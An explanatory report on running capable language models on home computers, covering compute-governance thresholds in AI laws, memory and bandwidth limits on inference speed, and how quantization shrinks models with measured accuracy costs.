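# Running capable AI models on consumer hardware, and what that means for controlling AI through computing power

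## Training, inference and why governments regulate computing power

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly run in large companies' data centres. Many also run on consumer hardware: a phone, a laptop, or a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card. A person who downloads one of these models can use it without an account or an internet connection, and no company keeps a record of the questions. Governments have based much of their AI regulation on computing power, or "compute", because creating the most capable models takes enormous amounts of it. Steering AI by controlling chips and computing power is called compute governance, and it offers no obvious way to control models that people run on their own devices.

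### What it takes to build a model, and what it takes to run one

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, stored in a file. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To produce an answer, a computer combines the tokens so far with the weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

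Training sets a model's weights. A developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. It leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone with the weights file and a suitable computer can do it.

As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to change the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). A 500-token answer takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁴, so the model would have to write more than 90 billion such answers before its inference used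 as much computation as its training. The European Commission puts the price of a training run of 10²⁵ operations in the tens of millions, which the developer pays once. Anyone who later obtains the weights pays only for the machine and electricity to run the model.

Across all users, though, inference takes more computing power than training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about four units of inference compute to one of training, and Amazon's cloud division has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its machine-learning workload. A company serving millions of people needs thousands of chips for inference, while one person asking one question needs very little computing power. Most of the difficulty with governing inference comes from this difference.

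### Why chips appealed to regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, makes the fullest case for compute governance. It starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody publishes them, others can copy them at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. A chip, however, is a physical object that only one person can use at a time.

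From this they derive four properties that make compute governable. Large training runs are detectable because they need large facilities. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, of the kind Amazon has announced, draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in an industrial building with its own cooling and power supply. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds the chips can refuse to sell them, rent them out or switch them on. It can be counted in chips or in operations per second. Finally, its supply is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre graphics processors.

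Detectability is the weakest of these, even for training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulated training runs spread over many small sites, each below the size that a proposed international regime would monitor. In the simulation, 625 such sites matched the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. With ordinary 100-megabit connections, a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about three times as much as in a single data centre, which would only inconvenience a well-funded evader.

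Inference was a weak point in the argument from the start, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. One of their main reasons for regulating development is that regulating use would fail, because a single copy of a model needs so little compute that nobody can reliably find the computers running it. They concede that compute governance works less well on small deployments, particularly once the weights are public. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated to protect privacy. The US chip export controls they describe similarly targeted data-centre hardware and made exceptions for gaming chips. Home computers therefore fell outside compute governance partly because its advocates wanted them to. The advocates were counting on dangerous models staying too large to run on home computers. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues expected a single copy of a frontier model (one of the most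 capable models) to need perhaps a few dozen chips, and they did not expect phone chips to be suited to running the most powerful systems.

### The thresholds and what they leave out

Legislators turned the argument into law by means of thresholds. Above a certain number of training operations, the developer takes on extra duties.

| Instrument | Size test | Who carries the duties | Status, December 2026 |
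|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Provider of the model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Company developing the model | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Whoever trained the model | In force |
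| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Whoever trained the model | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Whoever trained the model | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above the computing threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent, and it can change the threshold. The American state laws have no provision for designating smaller models. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model solely as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes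 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models had passed that figure by July 2026, with about 30 projected by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

None of these instruments counts the operations spent on inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the European, federal American and British regimes and found that none of them addresses it. He summarises compute governance today as "a governance of training". This is also true of the state laws. California's total includes only the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

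The duties also stay with the developer, even those that concern what happens after release. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. New York comes closest to regulating the running of a model, because the bill text from the New York State Senate forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But a large frontier developer is by definition a company that trained a frontier model, so firms that only use, license or host other people's models fall outside the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. In Europe, somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training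 compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Hardly any hobbyist will use that much. The AI Act's separate chapters on prohibited practices and high-risk uses apply whatever the size of the model, but they do not regulate through compute.

Most models that fit on consumer hardware fall below the thresholds. By the six-operations rule, a developer would have to train a model of 8 billion weights on about 200 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about thirteen times as many tokens as the same rule implies for Llama 3.1 405B. A model of 100 billion weights, which a well-equipped home machine can hold in compressed form, would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens, which is possible, but would need ten times as many to reach the American threshold. Even much bigger models can stay below the European threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained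 its V3 model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, which means training a smaller model on the frontier model's outputs. This was the only provision in the state laws that could have covered a small, capable model derived from a large one. The March 2026 amendment deleted it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

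A different complaint is that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons at greater length, or produces many attempts and selects among them, and all of that is inference. Ansari gives the illustration of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in one pass, and perhaps only 10²⁴ when it spends heavily on each answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* therefore proposes scoring models on a weighted sum of two logarithms:

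score = a · log(training compute) + b · log(inference compute)

This is probably a better measure of what a model can do. It would not help much with private machines, where the user decides how long the model runs and nobody else sees the second number.

The US government has meanwhile moved away from compute altogether. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability, so a small model could in principle qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize a licensing requirement.

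### Downloadable, hosted and local

Arguments about open models tend to run together three situations that differ in who, apart from the user, is in a position to intervene.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, whatever hardware it needs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 this way in early 2025 and cannot recall the copies. But *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) notes that the full model has to run on several servers in a data centre. Most individuals can therefore download the model but not run it.

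People can also run downloaded weights on company or rented servers. The American firm Groq does this with Meta's Llama models and sells access over the internet. Although the weights are open, Groq can log customers' requests, refuse them and close accounts, much as OpenAI can. Customers who rent bare servers and install a model themselves have more privacy, but the cloud provider still knows who is paying and for how many chips. Cloud providers already collect such data for billing, which is why Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates it among the few monitoring tools that are ready to use.

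A locally runnable model fits on consumer hardware and answers at a usable speed. One example is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. Sokhansanj ran a variant of it on a MacBook Pro. After downloading such a model, the user can run it without anyone else hosting it or renting them the hardware.

"Downloadable" describes the model file, while the other two situations concern where the file runs, and a model can move from one of those two to the other. Programmers have compressed DeepSeek-R1 enough to run on expensive consumer machines. Compression like this is why the list of models that can run locally keeps growing without anyone training a new one.

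### The claim that inference compute is ungovernable

Sokhansanj is pessimistic about regulating open models on personal devices, which he calls "invisible to regulators". He argues that checking what people do with them would require the authorities to monitor private computers, which he considers impractical and a violation of individual rights. This argument is easily extended to the general claim that inference compute is ungovernable.

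The claim is wrong as a general statement, because Groq and OpenAI both run inference in data centres, on chips that governments can count and through companies they can regulate. Sastry and colleagues made the same point about frontier models in 2024, noting that a large share of the computing that serves them is in a fairly small number of buildings. The narrower claim about consumer hardware remains, and whether it should worry anyone depends on three questions.

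One question is which kinds of misuse need only inference. Writing a fraudulent email takes one copy of a model and a few seconds. An operation that needs thousands of copies running at once, or a long training run beforehand, requires a data centre, where the four properties still apply.

It also matters how capable local models are. If they trail the frontier by years, regulators who watch the frontier get years of warning about what will run on private machines. In 2025, Sokhansanj thought the gap was a matter of months.

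The last question is whether local use escapes monitoring. Nobody logs the prompts on a private laptop, and Ansari, whose taxonomy of inference-time controls is the most detailed so far, treats such machines as a gap in its coverage. But a person who means to do harm usually also has to act outside the laptop, such as by sending emails, breaking into a network or ordering materials, and other people may be monitoring those activities.

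## What limits a model on a home computer: memory, bandwidth and time

A model is useful on a home computer only if it fits in the machine's memory and the chip can read that memory quickly enough. The reading speed, called memory bandwidth, determines how fast the model generates text. Manufacturers publish both memory size and bandwidth, so anyone can estimate which models a given computer can run and how fast.

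### From the weights file to the answer

When a user starts a local model, the software copies the weights from the drive into memory. On a gaming PC, this is the graphics card's own memory. On Macs and some newer Windows laptops, it is a single pool that the processor and graphics chip share. Loading usually takes seconds and happens once per session.

Next the computer processes the prompt. It has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can read a block of weights from memory and apply it to every token before reading the next block. Each read supplies thousands of multiplications, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast this step runs. The computer also saves some intermediate results for each token, called the attention state (or KV cache), so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word.

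When a model writes its answer, each new token depends on the one before, so the computer produces tokens one at a time and must read the weights again for each. It does only two operations with each weight. Nvidia says its DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, can do 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers and read 273 GB a second from memory. It could therefore do about 3,700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a byte holds two 4-bit weights, which need only four operations. While it writes for a single user, the chip does about a thousandth of the arithmetic it is capable of, and a chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would write no faster.

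Apple's comparison of its M5 and M4 laptop chips separates the effects of arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The M5 has new circuits for matrix arithmetic, but only 28% more memory bandwidth (153 GB a second against 120). In Apple's tests, the M5 produced the first token of an answer up to about four times as fast as the M4, but later tokens only 19 to 27% faster, just under the gain in bandwidth.

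### The formulas

The memory a model needs is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + attention state

Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each. Hobbyists and companies then republish them at about 4 bits, rounding each number more coarsely, which shrinks the weights to between a quarter and a third of their original size. The attention state grows with the length of the conversation:

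attention state in bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each layer saves two lists of numbers for every token, a "key" and a "value". The heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer.

For a single user, the ceiling on writing speed is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so for each token the computer must read all the weights plus the attention state so far.

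A mixture-of-experts model needs as much memory as a dense model of the same size, but the computer reads far fewer of its weights for each token. Most of the parameters are divided into blocks, called experts. For each token, a small router inside the model picks a few experts, and the computer reads only those. The others have to stay in memory because the next token may need them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash Next, as the cloud company Vultr describes it, has 512 experts and uses 11 at a time, so 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters are active. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up more than 60 GB, but the computer reads only about 3 GB of weights for each token.

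Petu, a commenter in anana_'s thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* on the forum Hacker News, posted a test of this on an RTX 3090, an older gaming card. Two Qwen models had files of almost the same size, 15.9 and 15.7 GB. The dense model, with 27 billion parameters, generated 39 tokens a second. The mixture-of-experts model, with 35 billion parameters of which 3 billion are active, generated 144. This was about 3.7 times as fast, well short of the ninefold gain expected from the active parameters alone, because some of the work for each token does not shrink with the number of active parameters.

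### Qwen3.8-27B on three machines

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, in August 2026. The formula gives a size of 54 GB at 16 bits. In bartowski's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, the 16-bit download is 54.66 GB, close to that estimate, and the 8-bit download is 29.12 GB. The version recommended for most people is 17.77 GB, or about 5.2 bits per weight. It is labelled 4-bit but averages more because it keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

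The attention state needs memory in addition to the weights. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that built the model, only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, with 4 heads of 256 numbers each for keys and the same for values. The other 48 keep a fixed-size summary. The full-attention layers therefore store 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per token, or about 65 KB at 16 bits. A conversation that fills the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens needs about 17 GB for these numbers, as much as the compressed weights. Storing them at 8 bits halves this.

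The fastest gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB a second, according to Baseten's *Local Inference*. Dividing that bandwidth by the 17.77 GB file size gives a ceiling of about 101 tokens a second. The most detailed measurements come from *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, by gittensor-model-hub, which prepared its own 18.8 GB version for this card. That version's ceiling is 95 tokens a second, and its measured speed was 80.6. With about 61,000 tokens already in the conversation, the attention state adds 2 GB to every read, which lowers the ceiling to 86, and the measured speed fell to 74.3. The real ceilings are somewhat higher, because the 18.8 GB includes image-processing layers and a vocabulary table that the card barely reads while writing text.

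Other setups fall further below their speed ceilings. Hessling ran the previous model in the series, Qwen3.6-27B, from a 19 GB file on the same card with the popular program llama.cpp, and averaged 55 tokens a second. In gittensor-model-hub's tests, a rival 22.7 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B ran at only 42.4 tokens a second, about half its ceiling. Those results probably favor gittensor-model-hub's own version, because it ran the two versions on different software and has an interest in the outcome.

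Speculative decoding offers a way past the ceiling. A much smaller model, the drafter, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. A single read of the weights then yields several tokens instead of one. Gittensor-model-hub trained a 1.41 GB drafter for this model and reached 155.8 tokens a second with identical output, keeping an average of 2.9 tokens per pass. The drafter also takes up memory, which cuts the longest possible conversation from 262,000 tokens to about 116,000.

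A laptop with 128 GB of shared memory can hold the model many times over, but generates text much more slowly. Nvidia's RTX Spark laptops have a memory bandwidth of up to 300 GB a second, according to LaptopMedia's *Surface Laptop Ultra*, which limits the 17.77 GB model to about 17 tokens a second. The 600 GB a second reported in some early coverage is the speed of the link between the processor and the graphics chip, according to users in the Nvidia forum thread *Spark CPU*.

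The closest measured comparison comes from the DGX Spark, which has nearly the same chip. Pilcothink, who posted *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound* on Nvidia's forum, measured 17 to 22 tokens a second with a 20.8 GB version. That exceeds the ceiling of 13 without drafting because the test used the drafting layers built into the model. Another user replied that most people would find this painfully slow for chat or coding, and that mixture-of-experts models of nearly the same ability run at 50 to 80 tokens a second on the same machine. Apple's best laptops do better. oMLX's *Qwen3.6-27B-mxfp8* lists 16.5 tokens a second for the previous model on an M5 Max, at 8 bits and without a drafter. At the same memory-reading speed, a 17.77 GB file would give about 25 tokens a second.

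The model does not fit on a phone in any useful form. Recent flagship phones have 12 to 16 GB of memory, shared with the operating system and other apps, and a theoretical bandwidth of around 77 GB a second. Even if the 17.77 GB file fitted, the ceiling would be about 4 tokens a second. Bartowski's smallest version, at 9.39 GB, might fit on a 16 GB phone, with a ceiling of 8 tokens a second, but its page lists the quality as very low. Baseten puts the practical limit much lower, writing that even high-end phones struggle with more than one or two billion parameters. Bandwidth alone cannot explain this, because a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would have a ceiling near 40 tokens a second. Heat and battery life are also limits, and Baseten lists both among the weaknesses of local inference.

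### Models that do not fit

By the same arithmetic, the largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). At 4 bits per weight it needs 377 GB, about three times what a 128 GB machine can hold. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 1.4 TB. Heavier compression doesn't make models of this size fit. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* offers the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model at little more than 1 bit per weight, and the file is still 397 GB.

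A model that does not fit in fast memory can still run, but very slowly. Software can leave part of the weights in a PC's ordinary memory, or even on the drive, and fetch them as needed, but the slower device's bandwidth then limits the speed. The 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen has 95 billion active parameters, so at 1.3 bits each, generating a token requires reading almost 16 GB. A fast solid-state drive delivers roughly 10 GB a second. A machine with 128 GB of memory could keep a third of the weights there and would generate about one token a second, so a 5,000-token answer would take about an hour and a half.

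The practical limit for a 128 GB machine is around 200 billion parameters at 4 to 5 bits per parameter, which leaves a little room for the operating system and a conversation. DeepSeek V4 Flash exceeds that limit, with 284 billion parameters and a size of about 167 GB as released, but users have compressed it further to fit on a single DGX Spark. One member of Nvidia's forum complained that these compressed versions score well on benchmarks but are inaccurate in practice and prone to making things up.

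### The cost in time

A model that fits in memory may still take a long time to finish a job, because current models reason at length before they answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs each model through a set of benchmarks called the Intelligence Index. Its *Qwen3.8 27B* records that the model wrote 128 million tokens on those benchmarks and that hosted services typically run it at 64 tokens a second. At that speed, writing the tokens in one continuous stream would take about 23 days. An RTX 5090 would need 18 days at 80.6 tokens a second, or between 9 and 10 days with the drafter. A DGX Spark would need 74 days at 20 tokens a second.

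The wait is more tolerable for a single task. Artificial Analysis gives an average of 28.8 minutes per task, which at 64 tokens a second implies about 110,000 tokens. The RTX 5090 would generate those in 23 minutes without a drafter, so a person with a gaming PC would wait no longer than a customer of a typical hosted service. The DGX Spark would take an hour and a half. In anana_'s thread, one commenter with a professional graphics card reported that the model often reasoned for more than an hour at a time on a hard problem without settling on a solution. Another found that a 4-bit copy reasoned two to three times as long as an 8-bit copy to reach similar quality, in which case the smaller file would save memory but no time.

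A model processes a prompt much faster than it generates text. Gittensor-model-hub's RTX 5090 processed a prompt of 1,967 tokens in 0.13 seconds, and would need 24 seconds to generate that many. Long prompts take disproportionately longer, because the attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. A prompt of 61,775 tokens took 8.5 seconds, and one about four times as long (242,686 tokens) took 90 seconds. Prompt processing time matters for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and rereads its notes and files. In the index run, the model processed 9.87 billion input tokens, 77 times as many as it generated. Much of that input was presumably text it had already processed, and software can reuse the saved attention state for such text instead of computing it again.

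### Batching, and why servers gain more from it

Since the arithmetic units sit almost idle while a model writes for one user, a computer can serve several conversations for little more than the cost of one. It reads each block of weights once and applies it to the next token of every conversation. This is batching. On the RTX 5090, gittensor-model-hub measured the following:

| Conversations at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
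|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6 | 78 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 267 |
| 16 | 68.2 | 1,029 |

When the card handles sixteen conversations at once, each one runs 15% slower, but the card produces thirteen times as much text in total. At that rate it could generate 89 million tokens a day, so writing a large volume of short texts does not require a data centre.

Long tasks reduce the number of conversations the card can run at once, because conversations can share the weights but each needs its own attention state. After loading the weights, this card has room for about 276,000 tokens of attention state, or about 17,000 for each of sixteen conversations. An average task from the index produces about 110,000 tokens, so the card could work on only two at once if each task had to keep all its output in its attention state.

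Weaker chips also run out of spare arithmetic capacity sooner. On the M5 Max laptop in oMLX's listing, running four requests at once raised the total output from 16.5 to 31.7 tokens a second, less than double. The DGX Spark does well with small models. StorageReview reached about 924 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model and 128 requests. *Benchmarking SGLang (gpt-oss-120b) on NVIDIA Spark (GB10)* (Chan, Siu and Cheung, 2025) tested the machine with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model about fifteen times as large. Total output scaled well to about 12 users and levelled off near 175 tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from small batches because each conversation uses different experts, so the chip has to read more of the weights as users join.

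Most of these limits do not apply to a company's servers. They have enough memory to hold hundreds of conversations and enough customers to keep them busy at any hour, whereas a home computer with one user sits idle most of the day. A different kind of model also suits servers. By petu's figures, a conversation of 200,000 tokens takes 13 GB of attention state in Qwen3.8-27B but only 1 GB in DeepSeek V4 Flash. For one user with a conversation of that length, Qwen needs far less memory in total, at 67 GB in full precision against DeepSeek's 168 GB. For a hundred such users, Qwen would need about 1,350 GB and DeepSeek about 270 GB.

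This probably helps explain why hosted access to Qwen3.8-27B is so expensive. Artificial Analysis lists it at $3.00 per million output tokens, against a median of $0.32 for open models of similar size. A model that suits a home machine well can therefore still be awkward to serve to the public.

### The machines on sale in late 2026

Buyers have to choose between faster memory and more memory. The table gives the maximum generation speed of the 17.77 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B, without a drafter, on each type of machine.

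| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC with RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 101 | About $5,000 |
| Mac with M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 819 | 46 | About $10,000 |
| Mac Studio with M4 Max | Up to 128 GB | 546 | 31 | About $4,700 in 2025 |
| RTX Spark laptop | 24 to 128 GB | About 300 | 17 | $2,599 to $5,900 |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 | 15 | About $4,700 |

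The figures for the RTX 5090 and the M3 Ultra come from Baseten, and the prices are for complete computers. The 512 GB Mac could hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, which makes it an exception to what this section says about size, but few households own a comparable machine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* priced the Mac Studio at about $700 more than a DGX Spark, which then cost $3,999. Gaming laptops fall in between. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX* lists the laptop version of the RTX 5090 with 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 896 GB a second, enough to run the 27-billion-parameter model at up to about 50 tokens a second.

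The RTX Spark laptops went on sale on 16 October 2026, starting at $2,599 according to *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (Chiappetta, 2026). That price buys much less memory than the advertised 128 GB. *TX Spark Laptops Are Here* (TWiT, 2026) lists Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra at $2,599 with 24 GB, about $3,700 with 32 GB and $5,900 with 128 GB, a version that had already sold out the day after Microsoft opened orders. AMD's rival to the DGX Spark is a desktop called the Ryzen AI Halo. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) notes that all these machines work best with 128 GB, while most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 GB and even high-end gaming models tend to stop at 32 GB.

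An ordinary laptop is therefore poorly suited to a model like Qwen3.8-27B. Unsloth advertises the model as running on 16 GB, but its own guide lists the 4-bit version at 17 to 19 GB. A 16 GB laptop would need a 2-bit or perhaps a 3-bit version, which would leave little memory for anything else. Android Authority calls running any advanced model on 16 GB without a suitable accelerator "essentially impossible", which is about right for a model of this size but overstated for small ones.

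Rising memory prices have made the gap harder to close. They rose steeply from late 2025, largely because AI data centres were buying so much of the supply, and by June 2026 the market research firm IDC (2026) wrote that memory costs had "exploded". This has raised the price of the DGX Spark, which cost $3,999 when StorageReview tested it. Volvoikar (2026) found it selling for up to $4,699 in June 2026, nearly 18% more. On the Surface laptop, going from 32 to 128 GB adds about $2,200, or $23 per extra gigabyte.

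## How large models are made to fit: quantization, distillation and new architectures

At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B takes up 54 GB, more than any gaming card can hold. The version most people run takes up less than 18 GB because its weights have been rounded. A model with 27 billion parameters can be worth running, even though the largest open models have about a hundred times as many, because of its architecture and how the developer trained it, often with help from a larger model.

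### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number. For every block of neighbouring weights, the file also holds the information needed to turn those whole numbers back into approximate weights. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, use a common version with 128 weights to a block. The program finds the smallest and largest weight in the block and divides the range between them into equal steps, whose size is the block's scale:

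s = (largest − smallest) ÷ (2ᵇ − 1)

Here b is the number of bits per weight. The program then stores each weight w as the whole number

q = round((w − smallest) ÷ s)

and, when the model runs, recovers an approximation of it:

w′ = smallest + s × q

If a block of only six weights runs from −0.31 to 0.44, its range is 0.75. Four bits allow 15 steps across that range, so each step is 0.05.

| Original weight | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
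|---|---|---|---|
| −0.31 | 0 | −0.31 | 0 |
| −0.12 | 4 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| 0.06 | 7 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.18 | 10 | 0.19 | +0.01 |
| 0.44 | 15 | 0.44 | 0 |

No error can exceed half a step, or 0.025. But 0.02 and 0.06 have become the same number, so the model loses any effect the difference between them had.

A single large weight can make the other weights in its block less precise. If the last weight were 2.69 instead of 0.44, each step would be 0.2, and the weights 0.02, 0.06 and 0.18 would all be rounded to 0.09. In smaller blocks, a large weight affects fewer others, but smaller blocks take more storage because each has its own scale and minimum. At 16 bits each, these add a quarter of a bit per weight to a block of 128. Removing a bit roughly doubles the step size. There are 255 steps at 8 bits, 15 at 4 and only 7 at 3, which is why losses grow so quickly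 at low bit widths.

### From calibration to models that ship in 4 bits

Rounding every weight to the nearest step ignores how the model uses it. GPTQ (2022) and AWQ (2023) take this into account by first running a small sample of text through the model. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in stages, each time adjusting the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error. It looks for rounded weights W′ that make ‖WX − W′X‖² as small as possible, where W is the layer's original weights and X is its inputs on the sample text. AWQ focuses on the weights that are multiplied by large inputs, because rounding errors matter most there. It scales up those weights before rounding them and scales down the inputs to match. The scaling leaves the products unchanged but makes the rounding error in those weights smaller relative to their size.

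Neither method requires the original training data or a new training run, so hobbyists can compress a model soon after its release.

Quantization-aware training requires a training run, so mostly the model's own developer uses it. During training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights, so the measured error includes the effects of rounding. The developer keeps a full-precision copy of the weights and applies the corrections to that copy. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the usual calculus doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The training program gets around this by ignoring the rounding step when it calculates the corrections. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work after rounding.

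Some developers now release models in 4 bits themselves. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, after using the later stages of training to prepare the model for a 4-bit format called MXFP4. DeepSeek V4 Flash averages about 4.7 bits per parameter as released. It makes little sense to ask how much quality the 4-bit version of a model trained for that format has lost, because the developer never offered a better version.

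MXFP4 stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number, which can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. These values are closer together near zero, where most weights are. Each block of 32 weights shares a scale, which must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale. Including the scales, MXFP4 takes about 4.25 bits per weight and NVFP4 about 4.5. The Qwen3.8-27B version that gittensor-model-hub timed on an RTX 5090 uses NVFP4.

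The MXFP4 format alone does not prevent a loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues converted a trained 32-billion-parameter model to MXFP4 without further training, rounding its intermediate results and attention state as well as its weights. Its average score on five reasoning benchmarks fell by 12.19 points. With FlatQuant, which first transforms the numbers to make them easier to round, the score fell by only 2.33 points, also at 4 bits.

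### How much ability the rounding costs

Most home users round only the weights, which does much less harm. Liu and colleagues tested this with mathematics, science and programming problems on models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. At 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.82 points on average and the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.36. At 3 bits, the large model lost more than 3 points and the small one more than 10. At 8 bits, the best method kept every model within a point of its original score, even when it also rounded the intermediate results and attention state.

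For a fixed amount of memory, a large model with low-precision weights is usually a better choice than a small model with high-precision weights. In one study, a 32-billion-parameter model at 3 bits took up about 14.5 GB, the same as a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and scored around 17 points higher on a programming benchmark.

Averages over many benchmarks hide larger losses on hard problems. When Liu and colleagues used FlatQuant to round everything in the 32-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, the model lost nothing on primary-school arithmetic, 1.40 points on MATH-500 (a mixed set of competition-style problems) and 4.17 points on AIME (a hard American mathematics competition). How a model learned to reason also seemed to matter. At 3 bits per weight, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which learned through reinforcement learning, lost 14.98 points on AIME, while the distilled model of the same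 size lost 9.98. The comparison included only one model of each kind, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

Quantization can also slow a reasoning model by making it write more tokens. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues used AWQ to compress the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026). Its score on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. A 3-bit file is about a fifth the size of a 16-bit one, so a home computer could write each token up to five times as fast, but writing 4.5 times as many tokens would use up nearly all of that gain. With GPTQ instead, the same model scored 71.6% at 3 bits and used 6,800 tokens. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, lost only 4 points on average with 3-bit AWQ.

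Lotfi and colleagues then examined the small model's wrong answers on MATH-500. At 16 bits it got 72 of the 500 problems wrong, and in 19 of those it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. At 3 bits it got 265 wrong and had abandoned a right answer in 139 of them. The compressed and original models gave similar probabilities for mathematical symbols. They differed most where the original was already uncertain, often at words such as "wait" or "but" that begin a new line of reasoning. The researchers made 50 such words less likely as the model wrote. This shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23% on average across their tests, mostly without lowering accuracy, and eliminated up to 58% of the errors in which the model had abandoned a right answer. Some of the ability that heavy compression appears to destroy is therefore still in the file, and a user can recover part of it without training.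 A safety test of a heavily compressed model could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

Both studies found that reasoning stayed about the same length when only the weights were reduced to 4 bits. It is therefore doubtful that 4-bit weights generally lengthen reasoning, although one Hacker News user's 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B reasoned two to three times as long as an 8-bit copy.

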